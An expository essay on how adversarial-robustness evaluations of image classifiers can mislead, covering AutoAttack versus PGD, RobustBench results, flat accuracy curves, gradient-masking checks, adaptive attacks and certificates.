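AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of the study's most robust MNIST model by at most 0.64 percentage points. The model had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3, and its developers had proved that at least 93.32% of test images were safe. AutoAttack's estimate for k-winners-take-all was much too high. It left 18.5% accuracy, while a longer run of Square Attack with ten restarts left 8.0% on 500 images. Croce and Hein therefore recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and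 do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack runs the same number of steps on every image that is still classified correctly. *Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) varies the number. It uses earlier successes to find starting directions that work against a given model, and it drops the images that seem hardest to fool so that the remaining steps go to more promising ones. This makes better use of a fixed amount of computation, but a single step count no longer describes how thoroughly the attack tested each image.

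### The dispute over fixed steps

Doldo and colleagues, who used fixed-step attacks in their work on cycles, argue that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD. They compared the two on seven models, with 500 iterations and cross-entropy loss, and ran Auto-PGD from AutoAttack's code. A positive number in the last column means plain PGD was stronger.

| Model | Dataset | Auto-PGD | Fixed step ε/4 | Difference |
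|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing ("edm") | CIFAR-100 | 56.48% | 45.02% | 11.5 |
| Adaptive smoothing ("trades") | CIFAR-100 | 51.01% | 40.30% | 10.7 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 38.46% | 38.93% | −0.5 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.41% | 48.19% | 0.2 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 70.09% | 59.05% | 11.0 |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 69.35% | 62.02% | 7.3 |
| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 58.38% | 59.61% | −1.2 |

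Carmon2019 also appears in the 2020 study, but the two papers report different Auto-PGD accuracies for it. Croce and Hein report 61.47% with five restarts of 100 steps and 61.74% with a single run of 100. Doldo and colleagues report 69.35%, 7.9 points above the five-restart figure, for the same network, budget, loss and test set. The fixed-step results are close, at 61.86% and 62.02%.

An attack lowers accuracy only by finding adversarial examples that the network misclassifies, so the 61.47% shows that Auto-PGD can lower this network's accuracy at least that far. Something must have weakened the attack in the later experiment, perhaps a setting or a software problem. Doldo and colleagues cite the comparison that contains the 61.47% to support their choice of step size, but do not explain the difference between the two results. An example included with the RobustBench software also suggests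 that Auto-PGD is stronger than ordinary PGD, though it uses only 50 images. One run of Auto-PGD left Carmon2019 with 54% accuracy, while PGD left it with 58%.

The other three large differences may have the same cause, but nobody can tell without a second measurement. Of the three models on which the attacks gave similar results, Auto-PGD was stronger on two. This is roughly what the 2020 averages suggest, and it does not support the claim that fixed steps are often the stronger choice.

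Doldo and colleagues have a better argument that the 2020 comparison was unfair to fixed-step PGD. It gave PGD five restarts of 100 steps each, and many of those steps were wasted if the attack had begun to cycle early. Their variant wastes fewer steps by restarting at each cycle, but it still left Carmon2019 at 61.92% accuracy, above the 61.47% that Auto-PGD reached in 2020. Across all seven models, it gained at most 0.34 points over the version without restarts.

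Neither paper gives evidence that the step rule matters much on adversarially trained networks. On Carmon2019, it lowers measured accuracy by about 0.4 points, and the targeted DLR loss lowers it by another 1.9. Doldo and colleagues left out the DLR loss because they saw only marginal differences from cross-entropy, so their comparison does not test the more important part of AutoAttack.

A fair comparison of two attacks would give both the same amount of computation and score them the same way. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which attempts this. AttackBench runs each attack within a fixed budget, keeps the best perturbation found rather than the last, and measures how far the attack's accuracy curve lies above the lowest curve that any attack has produced on the model.

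### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench grew out of the table of AutoAttack results. Croce and colleagues admit only defences that are deterministic, generally have non-zero gradients and do not run an optimisation loop for each prediction, since other designs often make gradient attacks harder without adding robustness. They also accept results from stronger attacks, so the leaderboard lists both each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest known accuracy under any attack.

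In April 2026, several entries near the top had a lower second figure. Most of the reductions in the table below come from attacks that use substitute gradients, the technique of Athalye and colleagues.

| Entry | Dataset | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Source of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 73.71% | – |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | Substitute gradient |
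| RaWRN-70-16 with MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | Substitute gradient |
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples made on another network |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 42.66% | MALT, an attack from 2024 |
| WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | Substitute gradient |

MeanSparse is added to a trained network to remove small variations in the network's internal features. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise accuracy by 1.0 to 2.1 points on the three networks. Under the stronger attacks, all three were 0.4 to 2.1 points less accurate with MeanSparse than without it. The first network with MeanSparse would have led the CIFAR-10 ranking on its AutoAttack accuracy, but it now ranks second, behind the same network without MeanSparse.

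The neural ODE model lost seven points of accuracy to adversarial examples that evaluators had made on its underlying ordinary network, without using the defence's own gradients.

Ordinary adversarially trained networks have held up much better. On RobustBench, eleven CIFAR-10 entries have a second accuracy figure below AutoAttack's because their developers also ran an attack aimed at many target classes, and the largest of these reductions is 0.13 points. MALT lowered the CIFAR-100 leader's accuracy by one image in 10,000. In all, 16 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries have a lower second figure. The two figures are equal for the other 83, but that may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

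Researchers still treat these numbers as the reference. *VanillaBench* (2026), from July, takes its robust models and their accuracies from the leaderboard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), from September, calls AutoAttack the current standard tool. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), from June, still ranks the WRN-94-16 network first on CIFAR-10. However, it shortens the evaluation by leaving out FAB, which it considers too weak to threaten the models it covers, and by testing only a quarter of the CIFAR images. It also argues that extra steps achieve little on images that are already robust. The resulting accuracies are about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

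## What a flat curve shows about a defence, and how to test it

Accuracy under attack may stop falling because the remaining images are safe, but most of the plateaus described so far had other causes. The table compares nine cases. In the first seven, another attack with the same perturbation budget lowered accuracy further, though the 52.9% and 7.5% figures each come from a sample of 1,000 images.

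| Model | Where the curve flattened | Likely cause | What lowered accuracy further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 42.8% by 80 steps | Loss nearly linear inside the box | AutoAttack: 41.6% |
| Pre-training, then adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 57.2% at 100 steps | Each run stayed in one part of the box | 1,000 restarts: 52.9% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.2%, typically by 34 steps | The attack entered a cycle | AutoAttack: 42.7% |
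| Smoothing blocks, ImageNet | 42.6% by 2,000 steps | The attack aimed at one random class | Aiming at any wrong class: 7.5% |
| Label smoothing, CIFAR-10 | About 73% by 40 steps | Poor starting points | 20 diversified starts: 0.15% |
| Ballot reader without borderline marks, budget 64/255 | 100% from the first step | The gradient was exactly zero | Logit-gap loss: 50.0% |
| Hyperprior compression, ImageNet | 79% from the first steps | The gradient was no better than noise | Gradient from an imitating network: 0.02% |
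| Nonexpansive network, MNIST, L2 limit of 3 | 20.1% by 10,000 iterations | Adversarial examples probably lie further away | No lower figure published |
| L∞-trained network, MNIST, L2 limit of 3 | Still falling at a million iterations (7.6%) | Gradients close to zero | More iterations of the same attack |

Each of the lower figures in the first seven rows came from changing the starting point, the loss, the target or the source of the gradient, not from running the same attack for longer. The length of the test also didn't predict the size of the error. The curve that took 2,000 steps to flatten was at least 35 points too high, while the one that flattened by 80 steps was known to be only 1.2 points too high.

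If the experimenter fixes the step size and the budget and uses best-so-far accuracy, a flat curve shows that this attack, from this starting point, gained little from the extra steps tested. That makes it less likely that accuracy is high only because the attacker stopped early. The logit-paired ImageNet network released by Kannan and colleagues would have failed even this modest test, because its accuracy was still falling when the default attack stopped at 20 steps.

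### From a flat curve to a claim of robustness

The usual argument has four statements, each meant to follow from the one before:

1. Accuracy has stopped falling as the number of steps grows.
2. The attack has therefore converged.
3. It has therefore found the worst permitted perturbation of each image.
4. The defence is therefore as robust as the measured accuracy suggests.

A curve can look flat before the attack has converged. The L∞-trained network in Qian and Wegman's test was still slowly losing accuracy after a million iterations. Two of the CIFAR-100 models that Doldo and colleagues attacked were also losing accuracy, but too slowly for the decline to be visible on a chart.

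An attack can also converge without finding the worst case. On WRN-70-16, the failed attacks had entered cycles, yet AutoAttack fooled the model on hundreds of the images that had survived. On the ballot reader, the attack never left its starting point.

An attack that finds the highest loss in the box can still miss a misclassified image, because such an image can have a lower cross-entropy than a correctly classified one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) make this point in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and call such a loss inconsistent. An attack's goal can also be too narrow, as when Xie and colleagues pushed each ImageNet photograph towards a single random class. A network that resists L∞ attacks may also have little resistance to L2 attacks.

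When the curve is flat, the attack may still have found an adversarial example for almost every input that has one. This was true of the CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bound propagation, but the evidence was its certified accuracy, which almost equalled its accuracy under attack, rather than the shape of a curve.

### The inference in recent papers

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues use a plateau in this way in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023). Their network computes a mean and a variance for each feature just before its last layer, draws 100 random versions of the features and takes a majority vote over the predictions. It can also refuse to classify an image if too few votes agree. They trained the network adversarially and kept the random draws fixed during each attack, so that repeated attempts could not succeed by luck.

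The table gives the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 when it is not allowed to refuse inputs. The baseline uses adversarial weight perturbation, a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

| Attack | Feature smoothing | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 54.61% | 53.92% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 54.55% | 53.87% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 10 restarts | 54.57% | 53.92% |
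| Six attacks together | 51.00% | 49.80% |

Addepalli and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that accuracy has saturated, and from the restarts that there is no gradient masking. They are probably right that there is no severe masking, since accuracy fell to zero at large budgets and averaging the gradient over many random draws did not make the attack stronger. But the plateau was at least 3.5 points too high. The six attacks ran for only 100 steps each, and the additional errors came from using other losses, step rules and targets.

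The baseline's plateau was 4.1 points too high, so the error does not indicate masking specific to the new defence. The paper's main claim does not depend on the plateau, because its main results use all six attacks, and under those the network still leads the baseline by 1.2 points.

The plateau was more misleading when the network could refuse to classify an image. Accuracy on the images it accepted was 67.9% after both 100 and 1,000 steps of PGD, but 56.2% under the six attacks. The way this measure combines several attacks may explain part of the drop, but not most of it. In a sample of 1,000 images, the share that the network accepted and misclassified rose from 20.5% under PGD to 33.1% under the six attacks.

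*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raises the number of attack steps from 10 to 500 and likewise presents its network's stable accuracy as evidence of resistance to gradient masking. Masked gradients also produce stable accuracy, so this test cannot rule out masking. The paper's comparison of three attack losses is better evidence.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* instead treats the fall in accuracy under PGD between 10 and 100 steps as a sign that the attack is working and has not stopped too early. That is reasonable, since accuracy would not keep falling if the gradients were useless. But a longer attack would probably push accuracy below the 76.10% reported at 100 steps. Neither a flat curve nor a falling one is strong evidence for a defence on its own, since both can be read in its favour.

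On current adversarially trained models, the remaining error is often a few points. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) ran AutoAttack and 100 steps of PGD on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 4/255. For twelve of its models, accuracy was between 1.9 and 6.0 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, with a median difference of 2.7. This changed the ranking of two models. A wide residual network led XCiT-S12, a small transformer, by 2.4 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.7 under AutoAttack, although 0.7 points is only seven images.

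### The doubling test and its limits

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises evaluators to plot the attack's success against the number of iterations for at least a few inputs. The curve should eventually reach a plateau, and if it doesn't, the attack needs more iterations. The paper then recommends doubling the number of iterations to check that the attack doesn't become more successful.

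They say that attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations. Attacks usually need more iterations when the budget is larger and fewer when the step size is larger. They mention Qian and Wegman's million iterations as an exception.

Under this advice, an attack must reach a plateau before its result is worth reporting, but the plateau is not evidence that the defence works. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest known defences, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, fail at least one. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several evaluations that later proved wrong.

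The doubling test can miss a slow decline. If accuracy falls by c points each time the number of steps grows tenfold, it falls by only about 0.3c points when the number doubles, because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30. With c = 2, a doubling lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, or six images in a test of 1,000, which an evaluator could easily dismiss as no change. At the same rate, a thousandfold increase in steps would lower accuracy by 6 points.

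The number of test images also limits what a flat curve can show. Suppose 500 images survive an attack, and all of them still survive when the number of steps is doubled. If a share p of all such images would fail after the doubling, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^500. This is below 5% only when p is above about 0.6%, so up to 0.6% of such images could still fail, at 95% confidence. If the test began with 1,000 images, that is 0.3 points of accuracy. The result also covers only one doubling, and more images could fail after later ones.

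It helps to compare runs whose step counts differ by a factor of ten or a hundred instead of two, and to use more images. The evaluator should keep the step size fixed so that both runs use the same attack.

Athalye and colleagues argue that if adversarial examples take one second to find on one model and ten seconds on another, the extra time does not make the second model more robust. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Both points answer an objection from some authors that no real attacker would run so many steps.

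### Tests to run after the curve flattens

The tests below check first for errors in the attack, because such errors spoil every later measurement. An evaluator should record the results for each image and count the image as a failure for the defence if any test fools the model on it. Average accuracies alone can hide that two attacks succeed on different images.

The first job is to switch to best-so-far accuracy, which catches the silent successes that Pintor and colleagues found but still misses adversarial examples that the attack never visited. The evaluator can also check that the step sizes add up to at least the perturbation budget, or twice the budget with a random start. A randomised defence may misclassify an image once by chance, so each successful adversarial image needs to be classified several times.

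The next test is to repeat the attack with a range of step sizes, such as the ε/100 to 2ε that Croce and Hein used. This can reveal that the attack has been jumping over a narrow peak in the loss or getting stuck in front of a dip. But agreement between step sizes is weak evidence that the measured accuracy is right, because on the network with a replacement training loss, all the step sizes gave nearly the same wrong accuracy.

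Restarts help when only some starting points lead to an error. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten random starts has been effective in earlier work. Ten random starts will usually miss an error if only one start in a thousand leads to it. Starting points at which the model's outputs differ widely can work much better than random ones, as they did on the label-smoothed network. Restarts don't help if the gradient is zero at every starting point.

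Running BIM as well as PGD adds little to these checks. Carlini and colleagues call the two nearly identical apart from the random start and recommend trying a different kind of attack instead. Versions with momentum also add little when they use the same loss and gradient. On one of the ballot readers, PGD and an iterated attack with momentum gave the same wrong accuracy for the same reason.

Using a different loss changes the attack more. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with two losses, cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), on 100 images for each of several defences. Defensive distillation trains a network so that its output probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1, which makes the cross-entropy gradient numerically useless. The distilled network kept 99% accuracy under cross-entropy but 0% under DLR. A defence that uses detectors to reject adversarial images kept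 3% under cross-entropy and 68% under DLR. An evaluator should therefore try both losses, and also target each wrong class in turn. Carlini and colleagues explain that an untargeted attack often works by lowering confidence in the correct class, whereas a targeted one raises confidence in a particular wrong class, so either may succeed where the other fails.

The evaluator can then raise the budget until the attack has no effective limit. If accuracy stays high or rises with the budget, the attack is failing. Passing this test does not rule out partial masking, as with the logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 network.

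### Attacks that avoid the defence's gradients

A gradient-free attack has less information than a gradient attack, so it should usually do worse. If it fools many images on which the gradient attack failed, the gradients are probably masked. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image. They also recommend at least one attack that uses only the predicted label, because a defence is less likely to obstruct such an attack by accident.

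If a gradient-free attack does worse than a gradient attack, that is only weak evidence that a defence isn't masking gradients. In Addepalli and colleagues' tests, Square Attack left the model with 70.4% accuracy, well above its accuracy under PGD, and they take this as confirmation that masking is absent. But they allowed the attack 5,000 queries, and Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks sometimes need more than 100,000. Randomised models also tend to defeat gradient-free attacks. Plain random sampling is even weaker than these attacks. If one perturbation in a billion causes an error, a million random tries have about a 0.1% chance of finding one.

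A transfer attack makes adversarial examples on another model and tries them on the defended one. Athalye and colleagues describe a defence that encoded pixels as ones and zeros and was combined with adversarial training. It kept 80% accuracy under its designers' iterated attack. Examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered that to 67%, even though the attack had no access to the defence. This showed that the designers' attack was failing, and Athalye and colleagues later reduced accuracy to 30% with a substitute gradient.

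Adversarial examples transfer best when the source model resembles the defended one. Carlini and colleagues suggest using a strong adversarially trained network as the source and making examples that it misclassifies with high confidence. Addepalli and colleagues instead used a normally trained network and at most seven steps. The defended model's accuracy fell by less than two points from its clean value, but this is only weak evidence that stronger transferred examples would fail.

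### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into automatic indicators. Each tests for a particular failure in an attack run and comes with a suggested repair.

| Indicator | When it is active | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | Use a substitute gradient |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% very close to the image | Average the gradient over noise |
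| Silent success | An earlier point fooled the model, but the last one does not | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still changing over the last ten steps | Change the step size or add steps |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a substitute model but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

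They begin with the first two on a small sample, because a full attack is pointless if the gradients don't work. After running the attack, they check the next three, make repairs and run it again on the affected images. If the attack still fails and nothing else is active, they try it without a limit.

They tested the method on seven defences. When they repeated the original evaluations, accuracy ranged from 32% to 95%, and at least one indicator was active each time. After they repaired the attacks, accuracy was between 0% and 9%. No indicator was active for an adversarially trained network that kept 48% accuracy, so the method did not flag every model that kept some accuracy under attack.

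The indicators can miss failures, partly because Pintor and colleagues compute three of the six on only ten images. On the ballot reader trained with borderline marks, 17.9% of images had a zero gradient. A random sample of ten would include none of these images about 14% of the time, and the evaluator would then see no warning. An attack that cycles can also pass the check for incomplete optimisation, because its best loss has stopped changing.

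False alarms are also possible. On six other defended models, an unlimited Auto-PGD attack failed on some of the ten images, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. For one of these models, Carmon2019, the attack with cross-entropy failed on four images. Yet the model's accuracy under AutoAttack, 59.53%, is only 2.5 points below its accuracy under plain BIM, and ordinary adversarially trained networks have held up well on RobustBench since. The attack may be partly at fault, because Auto-PGD's first step is twice the budget, so an enormous budget could send the image straight to a region with poor gradients.

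Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that no bugs remain. Even if no indicator is active, a stronger attack may succeed.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the stated threat model. It is the most demanding test in this sequence because the evaluator has to work out why the standard attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one of very limited use.

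Designers who try an adaptive attack may still not find the right one. Almost no defence papers included such attacks in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, even though the designers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

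In the method Tramèr and colleagues describe, the evaluator first reads the defence's paper and code to guess which component the defence relies on. The evaluator then builds a loss that targets this component, is easy to optimise and always rises as the attack gets closer to an error, adding extra terms only if the simple version fails. For defences that try to detect adversarial images, it is useful to choose a natural image from another class and make the attacked image produce the same internal features.

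A weak adaptive attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. Addepalli and colleagues designed six attacks to fool their feature-smoothing network. On 1,000 images, the strongest of these left 58.5% accuracy without refusals, while ordinary PGD left 53.3% and the six standard attacks together left 50.4%. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that the adaptive attack is the strongest one in the evaluation. When it isn't, the defence may have no special weakness, or the attack's designers may have missed one, and readers can't tell which from the accuracy figure.

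Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this work, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. AI agents have since automated part of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of published defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. The best agent succeeded on 21% of the implementations. A later version of the paper reports that several agents together broke 37%, along with 87% of a set of defences rewritten as teaching exercises. Those agents used models such as Claude Opus 4 from 2025, and newer ones can probably do considerably better. An evaluator can now reasonably ask an agent to try to break a defence before publication, though a failed attempt would not prove that the defence is robust.

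### Certificates where the model allows them

Only a proof of robustness, called a certificate, can rule out attacks that nobody has tried. Carlini and colleagues point out that such a proof usually covers only particular test images. For most adversarially trained networks, certificates are also too weak to help much, so the robustness estimate still depends on how many different attacks have failed.
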